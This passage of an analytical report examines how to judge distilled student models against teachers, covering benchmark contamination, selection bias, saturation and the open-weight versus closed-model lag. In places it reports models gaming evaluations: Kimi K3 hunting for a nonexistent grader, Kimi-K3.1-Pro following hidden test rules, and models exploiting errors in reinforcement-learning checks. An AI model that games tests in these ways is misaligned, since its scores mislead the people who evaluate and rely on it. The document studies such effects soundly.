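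In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 was on the high side of the scores on the altered sets. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the altered versions, nearly all the models would have scored higher on them even without contamination.

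Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much a model's score varied between altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, but chance could explain that variation. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

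Contamination remains a problem. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. A problem counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and reference answer and neither was in the prompt. By that standard, 96% of the HumanEval programming problems and 80% of GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" in one HumanEval problem. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% for HumanEval and 0.8% for GSM8K.

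Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This calculation assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked problem on its own, so it gives a lower limit on ability.

Comparing the leaked problems with the others gives a less pessimistic estimate. The GSM8K scores imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, and the model hadn't seen the others, contamination added about five points to its GSM8K score of 91.2. The true effect could be larger, because some of the other problems may also have been in the training data without the model reciting them.

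Public code repositories cause the same difficulty for tests of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to elicit what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview remembered of the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task. In one task on Django, a popular web framework, the tests required a parameter that was not specified in the task description. GPT-5.2 named the parameter in its reasoning trace and identified approximately which version of Django introduced it.

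Recall of this kind proves exposure but doesn't measure how many points the exposure added. To estimate that, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behavior. The share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that GPT-5.4-mini fixed fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the reports had very little effect.

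A disguise might make the work harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It fixed 17.3% with or without the disguise, and they conclude that the disguise removes familiarity without adding difficulty. The control is fairly weak, though, because the model lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks, and the same loss on the newer ones would have been only four points, or about one standard error. Familiarity is also partly a real skill, since a programmer who knows Django well will fix Django bugs faster, but it won't help much with a company's private code.

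Contamination can narrow the measured gap between a student and its teacher even if both saw the same test problems, because the weaker model gains more from recall. Suppose each has memorised 30% of a benchmark, and the teacher can solve 90% of the remaining problems and the student 70%. They will score 93% and 79%, so a 20-point difference in ability becomes a 14-point difference in scores.

### Training that resembles the test

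A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, software for the model to work in, and a program that grades the result. A developer who wants a higher score on a benchmark of terminal tasks can build an environment with the same tools and time limits, similar tasks, and tests in the same style. The environment doesn't have to include any of the benchmark's own tasks. It can also supply data for distillation if a teacher attempts its tasks and the student trains on the successful attempts.

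Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says that the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new versions of these environments, and that developers a little behind them, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. He argues that Chinese developers can currently keep up on any test that an environment can copy or mirror, such as the ten or so in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted combined score. He thinks that people who attribute these developers' progress mainly to distillation overlook the role of environments. If he is right, a student's benchmark gains may come less from its teacher than they seem to.

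Training on the test answers is cheating, but building such an environment is more like preparing for an exam by working through hundreds of similar questions, which does teach the material in those questions. Lambert likewise calls it naive to say that the Chinese models keep up only by overfitting to benchmarks. He considers them strong models, though less robust in some respects, such as handling long contexts.

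After training aimed at a benchmark, a model may do better on its few hundred tasks than on the much wider range of work they are meant to represent. Readers who assume the score is typical can then overestimate the model. Newly written problems of the same kind would expose a model that had seen the benchmark's problems in training, but a model that had practised that kind of problem would do well on them too. Detecting such narrow practice requires problems that differ from the benchmark in ways the practice didn't cover.

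MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, uses problems of that sort. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, for example by requiring lowercase file names. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept more than 80% of their original success rate, so most of their skill carried over to the altered tasks. The drop may also overstate how narrow that skill is, because the altered tasks could be harder even for a model that had never practised anything like DeepSWE. Testing such a model would help to settle that.

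It can be hard to tell practice from contamination. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention these ranges, but when Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. The model may have guessed them, since harmony textbooks give similar ranges. But when it was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule. Guessing would not explain that, but training on the test's own material might.

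Practice of this kind can also leave a model with habits that are useless in real work. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports on 2,544 attempts at biology tasks. Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, although its coding scores were close to those of newer and stronger models. This could simply mean that it is weaker at biology than at programming. More tellingly, it often referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and used many tokens trying to infer what the test writer wanted. A model that has learned to look for a marking scheme may misjudge what a client wants but hasn't said.

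### Picking the best of many students

Developers usually choose a student's teacher, question mix, filter, learning rate and stopping point by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest benchmark score. Suppose that 20 combinations produce equally good students, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will then overstate that student's ability by about 3.7 points on average, and this overestimate grows slowly as developers try more combinations.

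| Equally good recipes tried | Expected overestimate for the best one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Each student's score is the sum of its ability and some luck, so picking the highest score favours students who were lucky. The chosen student's luck on a fresh test has no influence on the choice, so it averages zero and the student's expected score matches its ability. If the developer runs all 20 students on the fresh test and picks again, the winning score will again tend to overstate the student's ability.

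The invented student from earlier scored 78 on maths against its teacher's 80, a recovery ratio of 95%. If it was the highest scorer among 20 equally good students, we should expect its true level to be about 74.3 and its recovery ratio about 86%. The teacher's 80 may be a little high too, since its developer probably also picked from several versions.

Real recipes differ in quality, so picking the top scorer is still worthwhile. If the true quality of the 20 students also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would lead the average by about 5.3 points, and about half of that lead would reflect better true quality.

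The bias is worse on small benchmarks. For example, if every student has a 90% chance of solving each of 15 problems and a 10% chance of solving each of 15 others, scores from one attempt per problem have a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The best score among 20 students will then overstate that student's ability by about 10 points. Averaging 16 attempts per problem reduces the overstatement to about 2.6 points. But some recipes may happen to suit those particular 30 problems, and reducing the bias from that kind of luck requires new problems, not more attempts at the same ones.

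*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measures this bias on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons against a previously equal opponent.

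By the arithmetic above, a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between their scores. That spread is wide, so part of the simulated gain may come from real differences between versions. However, the researchers also entered several versions on the actual site, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a company can gain an advantage even when the versions are identical and their scores differ only by luck.

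### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the models that people want to compare get nearly everything right. A common model of test results makes the chance of success depend on the difference between a model's ability and a problem's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a teacher has an ability of 4, and training raised its student's ability from 1 to 3, closing two-thirds of the gap. The table shows how the teacher and the student, before and after training, would score on tests of different difficulty.

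| Difficulty | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 49% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 5% | 12% | 36% |

The student appears almost equal to its teacher on the easiest test, but at difficulty 4 it succeeds only about half as often. The recovery ratio falls from 88% to 36% even though the models are the same. If a developer finds a high ratio in maths and a low one on realistic tasks, the only reason may be that the maths test was easier. Very hard tests can also hide a difference between the models, which are only seven points apart at difficulty 6.

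An easy test could still reveal the gap between student and teacher, but it would need many more problems than a harder one. With 500 problems of difficulty 0, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. With 100 problems of difficulty 4, it would be about 3.5.

SWE-Bench Pro shows how quickly models can approach the maximum score on a benchmark. According to OpenAI, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its public tasks in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and tested 11 systems on the remaining 642. The systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the full set, and between 52.9% and 98.0% on a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks.

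A score on the full set can hide a wider gap on the hard tasks. GPT-6-Astra scored 96.9% overall and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9%. They tied on the 591 easier tasks, but GPT-6-Astra solved 46 of the 51 hard ones and Gemini solved 30.

The way Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks may exaggerate this difference. They classed a task as hard if at least two of five model families failed it. If the reported scores come from the same runs, a system's unlucky failures would have helped determine which tasks counted as hard, and it might do better on them in a second attempt. But luck is unlikely to explain all of a 16-task difference.

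The results also don't fit a single scale of ability and difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2% on the full set, slightly below Gemini, but solved 88.2% of the hard tasks while Gemini solved 58.8%, so Claude must have failed more of the easy ones. The formula is therefore useful for understanding saturation but less useful for predicting how two particular models will compare.

A benchmark can also saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Contamination can push a score above such a limit, because a model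 that remembers the original fix can reproduce the details that the faulty tests check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a new benchmark distinguishes between current models, developers improve their scores until it saturates, and everyone moves on to another. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones therefore depend on which benchmarks they include.

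### Why a score is still evidence

Benchmark scores still have some value, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including some that resemble paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The scores covered 12 benchmarks, and 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all 12. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, stand in for professional work or the use of tools over many steps.

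Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. If you know only that a model does well on science questions, you can reasonably expect it to do well on GDPval.

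Part of this pattern comes from comparing older models with newer ones, which tend to be better at everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. A teacher and a student released in the same month can't differ because of this trend, so the correlation is weaker evidence about them. The 96 configurations include some models at more than one setting, so they represent fewer than 96 independent models.

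Zhu also tried to predict the scores on each work benchmark from the other 11. With the methods that predicted best, three factors did slightly better than one, so a single number doesn't fully capture what models can do. With another type of method, one factor did better. The work benchmarks did not form a separate group.

Other analyses have found a strong common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, because tests that measure largely the same thing provide less evidence than their number suggests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports a common factor, but it finds almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Some correlations in that analysis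 rest on as few as five models, so this exception may be due to chance.

Even with a correlation of 0.79, models with the same benchmark score can differ widely on realistic tasks. If scores on those tasks had a standard deviation of 15 points across models, predictions from the benchmark would typically be off by about 9 points, and two models with equal benchmark scores would typically differ by about 13. The invented student trails its teacher by 28 points, which would be unusual for two such models picked at random. But when a developer distils a student on maths traces and selects it by its maths score, the training raises that score directly, so the usual relationship between the score and other work may not hold.

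## What the gap between open-weight and closed models shows

Most public debate about distillation concerns the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which companies offer only through their own products and interfaces. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of training on the outputs of closed models such as Claude. If the accusations are true, these developers' models are students that people use for realistic work, unlike most of the small models in experiments.

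Open-weight models are imperfect examples of student models, though. Their developers disclose little of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from a particular teacher. An open-weight model is also built on its own base model, has usually gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, and may have learned from several teachers, including its developer's own specialist models. Developers' computing budgets differ too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Models built with so much less computing power would probably trail even if their developers had never used outputs from other companies' models.

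### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

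By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed. The lag also changes in jumps, since one extra point on the index can shorten it by two or three months if closed developers release better models that often. And the lag doesn't measure how much better the newest closed model is. Kimi scored 337 on the index when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

Even perfect distillation would leave some lag, because a developer has to collect the teacher's text, train on it and release the result, and by then the closed developer may have a newer model. So a lag of two or three months does not by itself mean that the student learned badly. Comparing one model's lags on different tests is more informative. The delay between teacher and student is the same for every test, so if the student had copied everything equally well, the lags should be about equal.

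### Longer and less familiar tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on several kinds of work. On its general index, leading open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cybersecurity tests. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. These figures come from different models at different times, so the larger lags may partly reflect a period when closed models improved quickly.

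Other evaluations come closer to holding the models fixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers both separate hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones.

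| Open-weight model | Lag on more familiar or shorter tests | Lag on less familiar or longer tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months (benchmarks DeepSeek reported) | About 8 months (government suite) |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (separate hacking tasks) | Nearly 7 months (simulated attacks) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months (separate hacking tasks) | More than 7 months (simulated attacks) |
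| Leading models on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public) | 8–10 months (private) |

The lag is longer in the right-hand column in every row. The scores behind the first row, in percent, show where the difference arises. V4 Pro appeared to match Claude Opus 4.6, among other models, on DeepSeek's own figures.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
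| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Maths | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting tools in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
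| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three benchmarks. To calculate the lag, CAISI estimated each model's ability using the same formula, based on ability and difficulty, that describes saturated tests. It gave equal weight to each of five subject areas. Of the earlier American models, GPT-5, which was eight months old, was closest to V4 Pro in estimated ability.

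Saturation alone can't explain V4 Pro's maths scores. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. If that held for maths, and the OTIS-AIME problems were all equally hard, V4 Pro should have scored about 79% to Opus's 92%. Instead, V4 Pro scored 97%. An easy test could shrink Opus's lead but not reverse it, so V4 Pro must be better at maths problems, relative to other models, than at the rest of the suite.

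The two software benchmarks differ in a similar way. Opus's odds of success were about 1.3 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and about 1.9 times on PortBench, which isn't. Secrecy can't be the only factor, though, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI doesn't describe as held out.

The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates also depends on who chose the tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks for its own report, while CAISI committed to its suite before seeing results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

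The AISI results are more direct evidence about task length. The separate tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website, and models had five attempts at each. The main simulated attack has 32 steps, spans about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Errors that build up over the steps could explain this, but AISI cautions that the model may have lacked the skill for one particular step. The difference in lag is also smaller than it looks, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks and Opus 4.5 on the simulated attacks. The increase from four months to nearly seven is the time between the releases of those two models. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

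GLM-5.2 trails most on specialised work in some evaluations, but CAISI found a smaller lag in cybersecurity than overall. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cybersecurity ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was released in June, so it lagged by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity.

The comparison of public and private benchmarks uses score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers, who run one of the private benchmarks, list several reasons why the lag measured on private benchmarks may be too high. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight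 models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models slightly badly. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject. The researchers suggest that the lag on real work is longer still, but they call this speculation.

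### The tests where open-weight models were furthest behind

In April 2026, Lambert said open-weight models were very far behind on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, which tests models on writing code to solve unusual machine learning problems. Four days later, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a clear improvement. In the discussion below *How far behind are open models?*, one of the researchers agreed that an official score of that size would imply a lag of about five months at the highest thresholds it passed and eight or nine months at lower ones. That lag would be no longer than on many other tests.

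The gap widened again when the tests changed. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions to its main index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests picked up differences that the old ones missed. Newly released competitors may explain part of the fall in rank, but probably not the 18-point gap to the leader.

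### How much text came from closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company said in February that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified the developers from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with a fourth developer, Alibaba, of a larger campaign between April and June.

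| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent work, software engineering, long tasks |

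These are Anthropic's own counts, and they leave out anything Anthropic didn't detect and any use of other companies' models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) lists the skills that Alibaba targeted and notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) summarises a separate review that found such training but did not establish how common it is.

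Most of the targeted skills involve long tasks with tools rather than competition maths. Developers presumably collect data for skills where their models are behind, so distillation might have helped with agent work even if the model is still weak at it.

Some of the exchanges were attempts to obtain reasoning that Claude doesn't normally show. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction may leave out the false starts that make a real trace useful. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase.

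An exchange can be a single question or a long piece of coding, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of data volume. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The SFT dataset for the open model Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and Lambert expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models.

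### The dispute over what distillation contributed

Anthropic says that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that distillation gives them those abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. OpenAI has made similar accusations, including one that Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates to 12 February 2026. Its later finding that full reasoning traces teach a student more than summaries supports the claim that such text is valuable. But Anthropic's figures measure how much text developers collected, not how much their models improved, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

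Lambert argues that distillation matters mainly at the start of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on about a million good responses can introduce a new behaviour, and it helps most when a developer starts work on a subject where it has little data of its own, such as research physics. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest closed models as graders during reinforcement learning, because it would be too expensive and help too little. He also notes that Claude Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs.

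Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* and regards distilled text as a convenient way to start reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a base model could learn to reason through RLVR alone, though less efficiently and with odder results. In Beren's experience, the harder problems are building varied training environments and keeping models from exploiting errors in the checks, which a developer has to do for itself.

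Part of this disagreement comes from trying to divide credit between two stages that depend on each other. Suppose SFT on a teacher's text raises a student's success rate on a task from 0% to 5%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 60%. Reinforcement learning supplied 55 of the 60 points, but it had no successes to reward until the student trained on the teacher's text. The teacher was essential only if the developer couldn't have found those successes another way, such as by sampling many more attempts or paying experts to write solutions. The developer probably could have done so for common kinds of coding, but the teacher may have saved months in a subject where the base model almost never succeeds.

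Developers' own statements do little to help resolve the dispute. For example, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That rules out better pre-training as the source of the improvement, but post-training includes both SFT on a teacher's text and reinforcement learning, so the statement is compatible with either side's view.

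A lag in months also doesn't show how much a developer depends on its teachers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese models' abilities into those that come from domestic computing power, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. They count distillation among the American sources, along with smuggled chips and purchased training environments. They call its influence "plausibly significant" and ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. Two developers could both be four months behind today, but in a slowdown the one that relied mainly on copying would soon run out of better teachers, while the one that relied on its own training would keep improving and catch up.

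### Students that overtook their teachers

Some students have outperformed the models they reportedly learned from. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was Sonnet 3.5 and attributes much of its success to distillation from internal versions of Opus. This is his recollection, not Anthropic's account, but it fits the evidence that students learn well from teachers with a similar origin.

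Chinese models are a more disputed example. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and cited GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

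Developers' own benchmark results are weaker evidence that a model has overtaken its competitors. scaling01 observes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's results for Kimi K3, taken at face value, seemed to show that it had caught up with the best American models. On the Progress Index, however, the model was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

A student can overtake its teacher because it also learns from other sources. It may have a better base model, learn from several teachers with different strengths, or train on a task with reinforcement learning until it is more reliable than any of its teachers. A student trained only by SFT on one model's answers would be much less likely to overtake that model.

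### What could produce an uneven lag

V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in maths but well behind it on PortBench. Heavy training on maths and other common benchmark subjects would explain this contrast better than the idea that open-weight models are simply copies of closed ones from a few months ago. Such copies would trail by a similar amount on everything. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the contrast by itself, since it should have held back maths as well.

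But that training need not have come from a teacher. A developer could produce the same pattern with reinforcement learning in environments that resemble public benchmarks. DeepSeek's results suggest that large-scale copying of Claude, at least, isn't necessary to produce it. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to the other three developers, yet V4 Pro's results are among the most uneven. This evidence is only suggestive, because DeepSeek may have used other teachers or accounts that Anthropic never found.

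The recovery ratio can't show how distillation affects the gap between open-weight and closed models, because it requires the student's score before it learned from the teacher. Getting that score for a leading open-weight model would require training the same base model twice, with and without text from closed models, and putting both versions through the same reinforcement learning. If the version without that text did equally well on maths but much worse on long tasks, distillation would have narrowed the gap on realistic work, even though the version with it still trailed closed models there.

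## How to test whether a student has acquired the capability

A developer training its own student can measure what distillation added by giving the same tasks to the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. Outsiders can't run this comparison for a leading open-weight model. By changing the tasks a little at a time, the developer can also find where the trained student starts to fall behind its teacher, and often why.

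### Defining the capability

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability that its makers want to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they can't observe directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as for "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

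"Reasoning" is too vague a capability to test, because a developer can always attribute a failure to something else. A usable definition specifies the tasks, the conditions and the standard. For example, a student might count as able to do quantitative analysis if, when given the facts, it can answer questions that take several calculations, in any common format, well enough for a specialist to accept the answer.

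Bean and colleagues also suggest writing down what a contested definition excludes, giving the example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. For a student model, the exclusions should include writing in the teacher's style. Before seeing the scores, the developer should then decide which results would count against the claim that the student has acquired the capability, such as falling further behind the teacher when the same problems appear in a spreadsheet. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to excuse each failure separately.

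Most capabilities combine several skills. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a maths benchmark. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they want more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of the three. A developer can test each skill alone, or give every model a calculator so that arithmetic no longer matters.

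### Giving three models the same conditions

A model's score also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, the time limit and the harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, cites an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. In one of its environments, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. EconoTimes (2026) reports that, on the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% through an adapter for its provider's models. This 37-point difference is larger than most gaps between a student and its teacher.

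Faults in the set-up can easily affect only one of the models, because a developer often runs the student on its own machines and reaches the teacher through another company's interface. Lambert describes three bugs in the software serving Kimi K2 that kept its tool calls below a 20% success rate. After engineers fixed them, the same model's tool calls succeeded 99.9% of the time.

Using one prompt and one harness for every model isn't entirely fair either, because developers train leading models in their own harnesses, and a different one can lower their scores. It is reasonable to test twice. In one round, all three models use an identical set-up. In the other, the developer puts equal effort into finding a good set-up for each model, using practice tasks that aren't in the test. If the student matches its teacher in only one round, the developer should specify which round when claiming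 a match.

Scores also depend on the budget for each attempt. Lambert reports that time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 6 to 15 points. Budgets can be equal in tokens, time or money, and each choice can favour a different model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests that capped spending on each freelance project at $150 for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for other models, because Fable's tokens cost more and the lower cap would have cut off too many of its attempts. These caps are sensible for measuring what each model can do, but they don't show what each can do for the same money. When comparing a student with its teacher, it helps to report scores at two or three token budgets, along with the share of attempts that ran out of tokens.

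The original student needs to be measured as carefully as the trained student and the teacher. If it is a base model, it may be able to solve a problem but give the answer in a form that the marking program doesn't accept, which makes the training look more effective than it was. Suppose the original student's true level is 40, the trained student scores 60 and the teacher scores 80, for a recovery ratio of 50%. If formatting mistakes lower the original student's score to 20, the ratio rises to 67%. Including a few solved examples in the prompt usually prevents this, as does reading a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong.

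### Moving outward one change at a time

Realistic tasks differ from benchmarks in many ways, so a low score on them doesn't show which difference caused it. The remedy is to start from the benchmark and add one difference at a time, keeping the earlier ones, until the task is realistic.

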